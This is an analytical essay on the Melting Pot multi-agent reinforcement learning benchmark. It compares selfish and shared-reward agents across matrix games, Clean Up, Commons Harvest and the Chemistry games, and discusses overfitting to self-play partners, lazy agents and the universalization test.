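The payoffs also limit how many encounters an agent can have had. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a visitor earns 3 from an encounter with a pure cooperator if it cooperates fully, 4 if it defects fully, and something in between if its inventory is mixed. Prosocial OPRE's 5.5 points therefore came from fewer than two encounters in a 1,000-step episode, while selfish OPRE's 28.2 points required at least seven.

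This calculation assumes that the bots held only cooperative resources, but Leibo and colleagues say that the bots mostly collected those. If a fifth of each bot's inventory was the other kind, the prosocial visitor had at most 2.3 encounters and the selfish one had at least 8.3.

Selfish OPRE also had more encounters than prosocial OPRE in the other games. Among stag players, a visitor earns between 2 and 4 per encounter, so prosocial OPRE had at most 8.2 encounters, even if it always held hare, and selfish OPRE had at least 8.5. In *Chicken in the Matrix*, a visitor earns between 3 and 5 per encounter with a player who backs down. Among seven such players, selfish OPRE earned 72.4 and prosocial OPRE earned 21.2, a larger ratio than the 5 to 3 that the payoffs alone could produce.

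So prosocial visitors did badly among friendly partners largely because they rarely played with them. Neither baseline report explains why, and the causes below are hypotheses.

Agents trained with shared reward may have learned that they don't need to play. When two cooperators meet in a prosocial group of eight, each of the six bystanders receives 6/8 = 0.75 points, the same as the two who took part. An agent therefore gains by arranging an encounter only if it would not have happened otherwise, and in a group of eight, others will often arrange one anyway. A selfish agent earns nothing by standing by, so it has a strong reason to seek out partners. In the test, a prosocial visitor no longer earns anything from encounters among the seven bots around it.

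Researchers call this the "lazy agent" problem. Leibo and colleagues mention it as a general difficulty with shared reward and blame it for the poor results of prosocial agents in the Chemistry and cooking games. It would also explain the results in the matrix games, but they do not make that connection.

The removal rule may also have mattered. Two pure cooperators earn the same reward, and in a tie the player who fired the beam stays while the other leaves for 200 steps, a fifth of the episode. A visitor that waits for others to fire gets about one encounter per round, which is worth roughly 12 points over four rounds. One that always fires first could have up to seven per round. A selfish agent loses a lot of reward when it is removed, so it should learn to fire first. A prosocial agent has much less incentive to be the one that stays, because whichever player stays earns reward for everyone.

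This could also explain the result with two friendly strangers. The eight prosocial OPRE agents earned about 182 points in total in self-play, while the six focal players earned about 71 in total in the test. If the overall total stayed the same, the two bots earned the other 111, or about 55 each, just by being quicker to start encounters. This is a guess, because Leibo and colleagues did not publish the bots' returns for that scenario. They do report that where bots were at least half of the players, the bots earned more on average with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. This could happen because prosocial agents leave encounters to others, or because they simply cooperate more.

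A third possibility is that the visitor couldn't find anything to collect. Agapiou and colleagues note that in the 2022 version of the scenario with seven cooperators, the green resources often run out because so many players want them. A defector collects red, which nobody else is taking, so scarcity would hurt a prosocial visitor far more than a selfish one. But scarcity may not have been severe enough in 2021 to explain the failure. Eight prosocial agents competed for the same green resources in self-play and did very well, so the bots would have to take considerably more than those agents did.

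Researchers could tell these explanations apart fairly easily by recording how many encounters the visitor had in each test episode, who fired, and what the visitor was carrying. Laziness would be the likely cause if the visitor stood still while carrying plenty of green resources, and scarcity if it wandered around with an empty inventory.

Under the 2022 rules, both players left after an encounter, so firing first no longer kept a player in the game. The better prosocial results that year are consistent with the hypothesis about the removal rule, but the payoffs, agents and scenarios also changed.

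### Selfish agents overfit too

Selfish training does not necessarily produce agents that adapt to strangers. In *Pure Coordination in the Matrix*, eight identical-looking players collect resources of three colours, and two players earn 1 each if they hold the same colour and 0 otherwise. Any colour works as long as the whole group chooses it.

| Partners | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
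| Self-play | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.1 | |
| Seven focal players and one stranger with a fixed colour | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Four focal players and four strangers with mixed preferences | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| One visitor among seven players of colour A | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| One visitor among seven players of colour B | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| One visitor among seven players of colour C | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.2 |

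A3C's agents earned 4.4 with one another and 4.0 with one stranger in the group. That looks like robustness, but a group that ignored the stranger completely would have scored the same. Six of each focal player's seven possible partners follow the group's colour, and the stranger happens to match it a third of the time. The expected return is

$$4.4 \times \left(\frac{6}{7} + \frac{1}{7}\times\frac{1}{3}\right) \approx 4.0$$

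The visitor scenarios are a harder test, because the visitor has to change its own colour. A simple benchmark is an agent that always carries the same mix of colours, with weights *v*_A, *v*_B and *v*_C. It earns *v*_A per encounter among A players, *v*_B among B players and *v*_C among C players. The weights add up to 1, so it averages 1/3 per encounter across the three scenarios, whatever the mix. The exploiters averaged 3.4 over these scenarios, so an agent that ignored its partners but had as many encounters would average about 1.1.

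OPRE averaged 1.0, V-MPO 1.4 and A3C 1.8. OPRE was designed to infer what other players are doing, but here it did no better than an agent that ignored them. A3C adapted somewhat. It did best among A players, which suggests that its agents had favoured that colour in training.

The scenario with four mixed strangers went much better. A3C earned 3.6, compared with the roughly 2.7 it would have earned if the focal players had met partners at random. Its agents could apparently pick out partners who were collecting the same colour as they were. That skill is useless to a visitor among seven players who all prefer another colour.

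*Rationalizable Coordination in the Matrix* has the same structure, except that players earn 1 each for matching on A, 2 for B and 3 for C, so a group has good reason to settle on C. Among seven C players, A3C earned 6.0 and the exploiter earned 8.7. Among seven B players, A3C earned only 1.3, while the exploiter earned 6.4. A3C's agents seem to have learned to choose C, which is the best colour in most groups, rather than to match whichever colour the others are using.

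The selfish agents also struggled with some partners in Bach or Stravinsky. OPRE earned 8.9 among Bach players but 1.3 among Stravinsky players, and A3C earned 8.3 and 1.7. The OPRE and A3C agents had probably both settled on Bach.

Selfish agents held up well with new partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they had learned to defect. Their self-play return was poor, at about 7, but defecting always gives a higher reward in a single encounter, so they could join a group of cooperators and score higher than before without adapting. Their good scores are therefore little evidence that they can recognize how a new partner behaves.

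A more general way to see the problem is to write down what training maximizes. Let *f* be the population an agent trains with, *g* the background population, and *R*(π, σ) the return of policy π with co-players σ:

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \sim f}\,[R(\pi,\sigma)], \qquad J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma \sim g}\,[R(\pi,\sigma)]$$

In Pure Coordination, one policy might always collect A, while another watches what the others collect and copies them. In a group where everybody collects A, the two policies behave identically and have the same *J*_train. Their *J*_test differs greatly, but training doesn't favor the policy that watches, and if watching takes a few steps, training favors the one that always collects A.

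### Earlier evidence

Self-play's successes made this weakness easy to overlook. AlphaZero, for example, beat opponents it had never met. Leibo and colleagues point out that researchers also tested agents for a capture-the-flag game, Dota 2 and StarCraft II against players they hadn't trained with, and that these agents ultimately beat human professionals.

If self-play in a two-player zero-sum game reaches an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, each strategy guarantees its player at least the value of the game against any opponent. Equilibria in coordination games don't provide this guarantee. For example, "everybody collects A" and "everybody collects B" are both equilibria, but a player who learned to collect A earns nothing with partners who collect B.

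Even in competitive games, the guarantee is modest. The equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors is to play each option a third of the time, which breaks even against everyone, including an opponent that always plays rock and that a better-adapted player would beat every time. In 2019, Vezhnevets and colleagues tested ordinary self-play agents and OPRE against opponents with a fixed choice, and the self-play agents showed this gap.

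In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) found the problem in a fully cooperative game. They built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare and serve food together. The players share all rewards, so nobody can exploit anybody. This version inspired Melting Pot's cooking games.

Carroll and colleagues trained some agents by self-play and others by population-based training, in which a varied set of agents learn together. They also trained a simple model to imitate recorded human play. The self-play and population-trained agents did very well when paired with themselves, but when paired with the imitation model, they did significantly worse than agents trained to play with it.

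A planning algorithm gave the same result, which suggests that the failure comes from assuming a partner will play optimally, or much as the agent itself does, rather than from reinforcement learning in particular. However, the planner that took human behaviour into account did better only when Carroll and colleagues gave it the exact simulated human model it was playing with. With real people as partners, the pattern was the same but weaker. Carroll and colleagues concluded from watching the games that the human-aware agents did better because they adapted to what the human was doing.

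The difficulty of playing with new partners is particularly easy to see in coordination games with interchangeable options, like the three colours in Pure Coordination. Two groups that train separately have no shared reason to choose the same colour, so they will agree only about a third of the time, however well each group plays on its own. Hu, Lerer and colleagues studied coordination with new partners in their 2020 work on a training method called other-play.

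Agapiou and colleagues cite both the Overcooked and the OPRE experiments when they warn that researchers may mistake overfitting for progress. Melting Pot's contribution was to test for this overfitting across many games, including games where the players' interests conflict.

Later Overcooked studies suggest that self-play agents lack experience with partners who have different preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where players can make onion or tomato soup, but tomato soup takes many more moves, so self-play partners all learn to make onion soup. An agent trained with a pool of these partners spoiled the plan of a human who wanted to cook tomatoes. The pool included different ways of making onion soup but no partner with a different preference, because self-play trains away preferences that lower the score.

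This resembles what happened in Stag Hunt, where a group that plays stag has no reason to keep a hare player for practice. It also suggests that training several self-play groups and mixing them would not fully solve the problem, since all of them might lose the same inefficient habits.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tried to measure how much of human play a single self-play convention covers. In a study with 25 people, it looked at situations in one Overcooked kitchen where different conventions call for different actions. The convention equivalent to ordinary self-play worked well in 50% of these situations. An agent that knows only this convention can therefore look competent for much of a game but be unprepared for half of the situations where its partner's convention matters.

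A more direct way to look for conventions is to put different agents in the same situation and compare what they do. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) did this with a population of Overcooked agents, for example by placing each one beside a pot with an onion in its hands. The same method would suit the Melting Pot baselines. Each trained agent could be placed on a map where every other player is collecting Stravinsky. Recording what it picks up would show whether it had learned to match its partners or only to collect Bach.

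## When does training on the group's reward help?

In the 2021 results, prosocial training helped mainly in games where one player's work or restraint benefits everybody else, and it usually hurt elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues' returns provide 186 comparisons between a selfish algorithm and its prosocial variant outside the zero-sum games (three algorithms on 62 scenarios with bots). The prosocial variant earned more in 44 and tied in three. Clean Up accounts for 18 of the 44 wins, and two versions of Commons Harvest account for another nine.

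### Clean Up

The selfish algorithms all scored 0.0 in self-play on Clean Up, where apples stop growing if nobody cleans the river. The table gives the 2021 returns, with the numbers of focal players and bots in brackets.

| Partners | A3C selfish | OPRE selfish | V-MPO selfish | A3C prosocial | OPRE prosocial | V-MPO prosocial | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.9 | 72.8 | 188.6 | | 0.1 |
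| 0: constant cleaners (3+4) | 91.5 | 330.6 | 280.5 | 380.3 | 290.7 | 354.5 | 722.6 | 69.1 |
| 1: free riders (4+3) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 18.7 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2: turn-takers, cleaning first (3+4) | 39.2 | 181.3 | 137.7 | 156.8 | 122.5 | 185.1 | 385.9 | 32.3 |
| 3: turn-takers, eating first (3+4) | 28.8 | 126.0 | 93.9 | 113.6 | 90.1 | 159.3 | 225.6 | 23.8 |
| 4: one reciprocator (6+1) | 35.7 | 76.8 | 65.8 | 144.9 | 124.9 | 250.5 | 160.3 | 29.0 |
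| 5: two suspicious reciprocators (5+2) | 53.5 | 134.4 | 81.8 | 194.4 | 150.6 | 271.7 | 256.1 | 42.0 |
| 6: one suspicious reciprocator (6+1) | 21.0 | 34.0 | 21.3 | 114.6 | 93.2 | 224.7 | 126.1 | 18.4 |

A clean river is a public good, meaning that everybody benefits from it whether or not they helped clean it. An agent trained only on its own reward earns nothing from the apples that others eat, so training does not make it more likely to clean. Once every agent stays in the orchard, no apples grow, and the agents receive no more reward to learn from.

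Shared reward gives the cleaner a part of what the others earn. It also means the cleaner loses no reward by leaving the orchard, as long as the others eat the apples it would have eaten.

A self-play score of 0.0 could mean that the agents learned to free ride or that they learned nothing. The scenario with constant cleaners helps distinguish the two. Selfish OPRE earned 330.6 there and selfish V-MPO earned 280.5, so both had learned to collect apples when others made them grow. Selfish A3C earned 91.5, not far above the random agent's 69.1, so it had learned little about collecting apples.

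In self-play on this game, only the prosocial variants learned policies significantly better than random. Leibo and colleagues don't limit this claim to self-play, but it does not hold in the scenarios where the bots do some of the cleaning unprompted. Selfish OPRE beat prosocial OPRE in scenarios 0, 2 and 3, and their mean returns over all seven scenarios were nearly identical (126 and 127). The prosocial variant did clearly better for V-MPO (211 against 97) and A3C (158 against 39).

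Shared reward helped in the free-rider scenario, but only to a limited extent. Prosocial V-MPO earned 28.4, the best result, while the selfish agents and the exploiter earned nothing. That was still only 15% of prosocial V-MPO's self-play score. Three of the seven players ate without cleaning, and the four focal players together collected about 114 apples, compared with about 1,320 for the full group of seven in self-play. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that all four focal players should clean at once, so that apples grow faster than the three free riders can eat them. Agents that had trained only with other cleaners had little reason to learn to do so.

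Prosocial V-MPO did best with reciprocators, bots that clean only while enough others do. With one reciprocator, its six focal players earned 250.5 each, more than the exploiter's 160.3 and their own self-play score. Together they earned about 1,500 apples, compared with 1,320 for all seven players in self-play, so the bot must have made the whole group more productive, probably by cleaning more reliably than the agent it replaced.

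Scenario 6 is harder because the bot cleans only while at least two others are cleaning. Two cleaners are usually the most efficient number, so an agent that sees three at the river might sensibly go back to the orchard. The bot then leaves too, and the last cleaner can't keep the river clean alone. The group therefore needs three cleaners, one more than is usually efficient. Prosocial V-MPO earned 224.7 in this scenario, against 126.1 for the exploiter and 21.3 for selfish V-MPO.

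*Allelopathic Harvest* has a similar public good. Its 16 players share 348 berry plants in three colours, and each unripe berry ripens at a rate proportional to the number of plants of its colour. Across the map, about 0.2 berries ripen per step if the colours are evenly mixed and about 0.6 if every plant is the same colour. Replanting therefore helps everybody, but it takes time that a player could spend eating. Shared reward raised the self-play score from 61.4 to 92.4 for OPRE and from 33.1 to 48.5 for V-MPO, though A3C's fell slightly. When four focal agents joined twelve bots that already planted one colour diligently, the focal agents only had to eat. The selfish variants earned 126 to 140 and the prosocial ones 14 to 39.

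### Commons Harvest

Restraint is the public good in Commons Harvest because a patch never recovers once players strip it completely. Nobody can guard a patch in *Commons Harvest: Open*, and the bots in its two 2021 scenarios harvest unsustainably and often knock other players out.

| Intruders among 16 players | A3C selfish | A3C prosocial | OPRE selfish | OPRE prosocial | V-MPO selfish | V-MPO prosocial |
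|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (self-play) | 16.1 | 51.2 | 16.2 | 64.0 | 16.3 | 65.7 |
| 2 | 16.1 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 23.7 | 16.2 | 24.5 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 5.5 | 16.7 | 10.4 | 15.9 | 13.4 |

The selfish agents earned about 16 regardless of the number of intruders, presumably because they stripped the patches themselves and left the intruders nothing to ruin. Prosocial V-MPO earned four times as much in self-play, but two intruders, only an eighth of the players, cut its return by 63%. It still earned more than selfish V-MPO with two intruders, but less with six.

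An agent that leaves an apple so that the patch can recover gains only if the others leave it too. An intruder that takes a patch's last apple also does permanent damage, which may be why the first two intruders do so much more harm than the next four. A straight line between the results for two and six intruders puts the break-even point at about five for V-MPO, four for OPRE and two for A3C. The true points are probably lower, since the losses seem to grow more slowly as intruders are added.

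According to Leibo and colleagues, the best plan is to harvest sustainably and knock out intruders that come too close to a patch. Prosocial self-play gives agents little practice at knocking out intruders, which they don't need to do when nobody in the group over-harvests.

Two other versions of the game put the apples in rooms that players can defend. One player can defend a room in *Commons Harvest: Closed*, but rooms in *Commons Harvest: Partnership* have two entrances and need two defenders. The table gives the self-play scores in all three versions, with the selfish variant first.

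| Version | Players needed to guard apples | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Guarding is impossible | 16.1 → 51.2 | 16.2 → 64.0 | 16.3 → 65.7 |
| Partnership | 2 | 19.5 → 20.1 | 19.0 → 39.5 | 21.1 → 45.3 |
| Closed | 1 | 50.6 → 16.8 | 52.9 → 27.6 | 99.4 → 26.1 |

In Closed, a player trained on its own reward already learns to harvest carefully once it controls a room. Shared reward replaces that clear signal with a sixteenth of a point per apple and removes most of the incentive to take a room. This comparison is the best evidence in the 2021 results that prosocial training helps when the game's rules leave individual and group interests in conflict, and hurts when the rules have already resolved that conflict.

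In the Partnership test scenarios, prosocial OPRE and V-MPO beat their selfish counterparts whenever the focal players outnumbered the bots and lost whenever they didn't. (Prosocial A3C lost in all six.)

| Focal players and bots | OPRE selfish | OPRE prosocial | V-MPO selfish | V-MPO prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 4 good partners | 18.8 | 21.2 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| 14 + 2 aggressive bots | 22.9 | 39.1 | 24.8 | 49.5 |
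| 10 + 6 aggressive bots | 36.0 | 47.6 | 38.7 | 52.1 |
| 8 + 8 good partners | 17.3 | 8.7 | 28.3 | 12.5 |
| 4 + 12 good partners | 17.5 | 3.6 | 35.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 + 12 aggressive bots | 71.5 | 45.9 | 102.4 | 52.6 |

The "good partners" are bots that each guard one entrance and harvest only their own half of the room. Their designers could not get agents to learn trust, so during training they penalized these bots for crossing the middle of a room. The bots then treated the middle as a wall, which in effect made each half a small version of Closed.

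Four prosocial V-MPO visitors earned only 4.6 each among twelve of these bots, although cooperative agents ought to suit such partners. The bots may have taken the rooms while the visitors stayed outside. In training, an apple in another player's room was worth as much to a prosocial agent as one in its own, so it had little reason to compete for a room. The same problem may explain why prosocial visitors earned so little among friendly partners in the matrix games.

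### Why shared reward can stop agents learning

The *credit assignment* problem is the difficulty of working out which action caused which reward. A simple model shows how much worse shared reward makes it. Suppose that an action changes the agent's own return by *d* and the total return of all *N* players, including the agent, by *D*. Each player's return also varies for unrelated reasons, independently of the others, with standard deviation *s*. A selfish agent has to detect a change of *d* against noise of size *s*. A prosocial agent sees the average over the group, so it has to detect a change of *D*/*N* against noise of size *s*/√*N*. The ratios of signal to noise are

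$$\text{selfish: } \frac{d}{s}, \qquad \text{prosocial: } \frac{D/N}{s/\sqrt{N}} = \frac{D}{s\sqrt{N}}$$

The prosocial agent therefore gets the clearer signal when an action's benefit to the group, *D*, is more than √*N* times its benefit to the agent, *d*. With eight players, *D* has to be more than about 2.8 times *d*.

Cleaning the river easily passes this test because *d* is close to zero and *D* is large. An action that benefits only the agent itself has *D* = *d*, so sharing rewards makes the signal 2.8 times weaker relative to the noise, and the agent needs about eight times as much experience to detect it. PopArt doesn't help because it rescales the signal and the noise by the same amount. The model is a rough guide, since players' returns in a real game are not independent and the critic removes some of the noise.

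More experience cannot help a selfish agent when *d* and *D* have opposite signs, as when it eats the last apple in a patch. Its reward signal is clear but reinforces the wrong action.

Training on the group's reward hurt most clearly in the Chemistry games. An agent in these games earns reward when a particular reaction takes place with the molecule it is carrying, so its own reward is already a good guide to what it did right. In Metabolic Cycles, prosocial training cut the self-play score from 237.9 to 5.1 for OPRE, from 185.6 to 73.7 for V-MPO and from 82.3 to 49.1 for A3C. The prosocial variants also did worse than the selfish ones in all 24 test comparisons on the two Chemistry games.

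Leibo and colleagues attribute such results to credit assignment and to the lazy agent problem, for which they cite Sunehag et al. (2018) and Rashid et al. (2018). An idle agent in a group that plays well has little to gain by joining in. Its first attempts will probably get in the way and lower everyone's reward, so it learns to stay idle.

OPRE's score of 5.1 looks more like the result of a whole group failing to learn the game than of a few members being idle. If one agent in a group of eight had earned as much as a selfish OPRE agent while the other seven did nothing, the average would have been about 30. But agents in this game depend on reactions that others keep going, so a single competent agent might have earned far less. Measuring each agent's reward before sharing would show which explanation is right.

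Some of the differences between selfish and prosocial agents must be due to chance, since each comes from single training runs. In Collaborative Cooking, no group learned to earn reward in self-play, so selfish and prosocial V-MPO both trained on almost no reward. Yet when one focal agent joined three bots in the Passable kitchen, selfish V-MPO earned 161.5 and prosocial V-MPO earned 251.7, and that second score is about what a random agent earned. The six prosocial wins in the cooking games therefore shouldn't count as evidence that shared reward helps.

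### The 2022 results

In 2022, Agapiou and colleagues again found that prosocial agents did worse overall. But in Clean Up, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random. They also did best in Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, and the Open and Partnership versions of Commons Harvest.

The Commons Harvest results are less surprising than the matrix game results, partly because the tests had changed. Commons Harvest Open now had seven players instead of 16, and both of its scenarios placed five focal players with two unsustainable harvesters, which knock other players out in one scenario but not in the other. The 2021 test with six intruders, which the selfish agents had won, was gone. A smaller group also makes credit assignment easier.

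In Partnership, two players now started each episode inside the apple-growing area. In three of the five scenarios, both were focal players, so they did not have to compete with strangers for a place there. In 2021, prosocial visitors may have failed to compete for a place.

The matrix games are harder to explain. In 2021 the prosocial variants won none of nine comparisons in Stag Hunt and only three of 18 in Prisoner's Dilemma, all in the scenario with six focal players and two cooperators. All three algorithms showed the same pattern, so one unlucky training run cannot explain it.

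PopArt is unlikely to be the main reason for the change. V-MPO already used it in 2021, and its prosocial variant still lost in both games. The payoffs don't explain it either, since raising the reward for defecting against a cooperator should have helped selfish agents.

The tuning may have helped prosocial agents, since Agapiou and colleagues chose settings partly by the group's total return in self-play, which is what prosocial agents try to maximize.

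The new removal rule is perhaps a better explanation, because a cooperator no longer missed a fifth of the episode while the defector that beat it kept playing. The two-player Repeated versions also had no bystanders, so an agent could not wait for others to earn the shared reward. Agapiou and colleagues name the two games in their summary but don't specify whether prosocial agents did best in both the Repeated and the eight-player Arena versions. If shared reward did best only in the Repeated versions, that would suggest that laziness was the main problem in 2021.

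One could test these explanations by training selfish and prosocial agents under the 2021 rules with the 2022 settings, and under the 2022 rules with the 2021 settings. Neither report includes this experiment.

The 2022 report adds evidence on when agents overfit. Agapiou and colleagues saved copies of each population throughout training, tested every copy on every scenario, and plotted the test returns beside the training returns, averaged over three runs. If a prosocial group's training curve rose while its test curve fell, the group would be adapting to its own members at the expense of playing well with unfamiliar players, and an earlier copy would have scored better on the test scenarios. If both curves stay near the random agent's return, the group never learned the game. The 2021 table has only final returns, so it can show a gap between training and test but not when the gap appeared.

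Both reports conclude that to do well across the whole suite, an agent would have to switch between selfish and prosocial behaviour as the situation requires. In a 2022 Clean Up scenario, for example, two focal players join five suspicious reciprocators, which keep one another cleaning once they have started. The best plan is to help clean at the beginning and then eat for the rest of the episode. A purely selfish agent would never start cleaning, and a prosocial one might keep cleaning after the bots no longer need help. The scenario's description says that at least three individuals must clean to get the bots started, but there are only two focal players, so one of the numbers may be wrong.

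### What happened to the bots

In 2021, Leibo and colleagues also measured how the bots fared, reasoning that effects on unfamiliar co-players may indicate how agents would affect people. They left out zero-sum games and scenarios where focal players outnumbered the bots.

On average, the bots earned more when playing with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. Leibo and colleagues find this unsurprising because the prosocial agents had trained to increase other players' rewards. The exceptions were Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking, where the prosocial agents had not learned to play well and so made poor partners.

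They also measured how evenly the bots' rewards were spread, using one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality:

$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |r_i - r_j|}{2m\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i}$$

Here *m* is the number of bots and *r*ᵢ is bot *i*'s return, with negative returns set to zero. If four bots earn 10 each, *Q* is 1. If two earn 20 and two earn 12, *Q* is 0.875, even though every bot earns more. Leibo and colleagues say that *Q* is 0 when only one bot earns anything, but the formula gives 1/*m* in that case.

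Prosocial agents usually did not increase inequality among the bots' returns. In Chicken in the Matrix, however, they slightly increased inequality while greatly increasing the bots' average return. Leibo and colleagues suggest this happened because not every bot could find a prosocial player to cooperate with or exploit.

The payoffs fit this explanation. A bot that plays "hawk", the aggressive option, earns 5 points from a player that backs down and nothing from another hawk. Under the 2021 rules, the player that backed down then left the game for 200 steps, so the first bot to reach it got the 5 points and the others had to find another player.

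The gains for the bots often came with losses for the focal agents. In Chicken, a single prosocial V-MPO agent among seven bots that back down earned 33.7, while a selfish one earned 76.7. A higher return for the bots also does not prove that the focal agent helped them. In an orchard, for example, a focal agent that stands still leaves more apples for everyone else. Comparing the bots' returns with what they earn when the focal agents do nothing would show how much of the benefit came from cooperation.

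## What happens when every player runs the same policy?

A population of specialists can still score well with unfamiliar partners. The 2021 suite has another kind of test that can reveal this specialization, the *universalization scenario*. It picks one policy at random from the focal population and copies it into every player slot, so there are no bots.

Leibo and colleagues want a fleet of self-driving cars to pass the test "what if everyone behaved like that?", an idea from moral psychology. They cite *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020), which found that adults and children facing unfamiliar situations adopt moral rules that would have better consequences if everybody followed them. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of such research, describes one of the study's cases, in which a few people can fish a lake with a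 new kind of hook and do no harm, but the fish population collapses if too many use it.

In symbols, if π_k is the policy of agent *k* and there are *N* players, the two scores to compare are

$$\text{self-play: } \bar R(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N) \qquad \text{universalization: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bar R(\pi_k,\dots,\pi_k)$$

In self-play, all *N* agents play together. In universalization, copies of one agent fill every player slot, and the score is averaged over the *N* agents. If the universalization score is much lower than the self-play score, the group depended on its members being different.

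This test needs no bots, so researchers could easily run it during training, but Leibo and colleagues point out that it would then no longer measure generalization. They included it because it helps diagnose failures. It exists for 17 of the 21 games. The other four are zero-sum, so copies of one policy would always average a score of 0.

### Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles

*Metabolic Cycles* has two cycles of reactions that produce food, and each of the eight players earns reward when the food it is holding breaks down. Both cycles use energy, which steadily dissipates. To make more energy, players have to bring together side products from both cycles.

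Each bot in this game was trained to produce food from only one of the cycles, called A and B here. The table gives the 2021 returns of the selfish agents.

| Partners | A3C | OPRE | V-MPO | Exploiter | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 82.3 | 237.9 | 185.6 | | 0.3 |
| Half the players are cycle A bots | 62.5 | 165.7 | 118.0 | 206.1 | 0.6 |
| Half the players are cycle B bots | 31.1 | 139.1 | 96.0 | 162.3 | 0.6 |
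| One specialist bot | 55.9 | 177.6 | 122.7 | 153.8 | 0.4 |
| Visiting specialists of both kinds | 69.8 | 138.6 | 148.2 | 156.4 | 3.1 |
| Copies of one policy | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.9 | | 0.3 |

When the same policy controlled every player, OPRE earned 1.5, less than 1% of its self-play score. In the four scenarios with bots, by contrast, it earned between 80% and 115% of the exploiter's return.

Leibo and colleagues conclude that some agents had learned specialized policies that rely on others to behave in a particular way. In the simplest version, each agent ran one cycle and left the other to its partners. Eight copies of an agent that runs only cycle A leave cycle B undone. Once they run out of B's side products, they can't make new energy and cycle A stops too, so the copies earn almost nothing instead of half the normal return.

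"Some" may be too cautious for OPRE. Its universalization score of 1.5 is an average over eight agents, so the returns of the eight groups of copies add up to about 12. If no group earned less than zero, even the best agent's copies earned at most 12 each, about 5% of the self-play score, so none of the eight could keep the game going with copies of itself. V-MPO's score of 6.9 is high enough that one agent's copies could have earned up to 55 each.

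Training never discouraged this specialization, because the same eight agents played together in every episode, so no agent met a copy of itself and both kinds of specialist were always present. Each cycle also produces food for the players running it, so even selfish agents had an incentive to stay in either role.

The scenarios with bots did not reveal the problem because they draw each focal player independently. Suppose that four of the eight agents run cycle A and four run cycle B. When four focal players join four cycle A bots, the focal group lacks a cycle B agent only if all four draws pick cycle A agents, which happens in (1/2)⁴, or about 6%, of episodes. A population with no generalists can therefore do well in these scenarios.

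Neither baseline report lists which molecules each agent carried, so the division into two jobs is an inference from the scores. The agents could have split the work differently, for example with a few of them mainly combining the side products.

### Which games show the fall

The drop is large in games where the group needs different jobs done at the same time and identical agents have no cue for who should do which. Leibo and colleagues' rough chart of the concepts in each game marks seven games for "task partitioning". Two of these are zero-sum, and in the two cooking games every group earned 0.0 in self-play, so there was no reward to lose. The other three are Clean Up and the two Chemistry games.

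In those three games, 15 populations (counting selfish and prosocial variants separately) had a self-play score above zero. The median population kept 7% of its self-play score when one policy filled every slot, and 12 of the 15 kept less than a quarter. In the other 12 games with this test, the median was 92%, and none of the 72 populations kept less than a quarter. The chart is only a guide, as Leibo and colleagues say, but it predicts the large drops well.

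| Game | Population | Self-play | Copies | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolic Cycles | OPRE | 237.9 | 1.5 | 1% |
| Branched Chain Reaction | Prosocial V-MPO | 84.4 | 3.1 | 4% |
| Clean Up | Prosocial V-MPO | 188.6 | 13.5 | 7% |
| Commons Harvest: Partnership | Prosocial V-MPO | 45.3 | 12.6 | 28% |
| Commons Harvest: Open | Prosocial OPRE | 64.0 | 43.7 | 68% |
| Branched Chain Reaction | V-MPO | 177.6 | 138.0 | 78% |
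| Prisoner's Dilemma | Prosocial OPRE | 22.8 | 21.9 | 96% |
| Territory: Rooms | A3C | 236.3 | 230.2 | 97% |
| Commons Harvest: Open | Prosocial V-MPO | 65.7 | 65.9 | 100% |

In Clean Up, the return is low if every player cleans, because hardly anyone picks the apples, and also if every player eats, because the river fills with pollution. Of the three prosocial populations, V-MPO had by far the best self-play score but the worst score when every player was a copy of the same agent (13.5, against 16.7 for OPRE and 20.9 for A3C). This would be expected if V-MPO's agents had divided the work most sharply, but each population was trained only once, so the order could be due to chance.

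In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a group earns the most when every player does the same thing, which is to cooperate. Eight copies of one cooperative policy therefore do about as well as eight different cooperative policies.

*Territory: Rooms* does require players to do different things, since each has to claim a different part of the map. But the players start in separate rooms, so nine copies of a policy that claims nearby resources divide the map without learning fixed roles.

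In *Branched Chain Reaction*, the drop in score depends on more than the rules of the game. Running one of the game's two branches more than the other uses up a critical molecule, so the group has to keep both going, and the bots each specialize in one branch. Selfish V-MPO still kept 78% of its score when every player ran the same policy, while prosocial V-MPO kept 4%. Leibo and colleagues suggest that choosing partners matters a lot in this game, which seems to make the test somewhat easier. That explains why a drop can be small, but not why the two V-MPO populations differ so much.

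One possible reason for that gap is that, with shared reward, an agent is rewarded even when its work only helps others or when it does nothing. A group of copies of an idle agent gets no reward, and neither does a group of copies of a specialist, because no one fills the other roles. A low universalization score can therefore mean specialization or idleness. The selfish populations in Metabolic Cycles are the clearest case of specialization, because a selfish agent gets no reward for standing idle.

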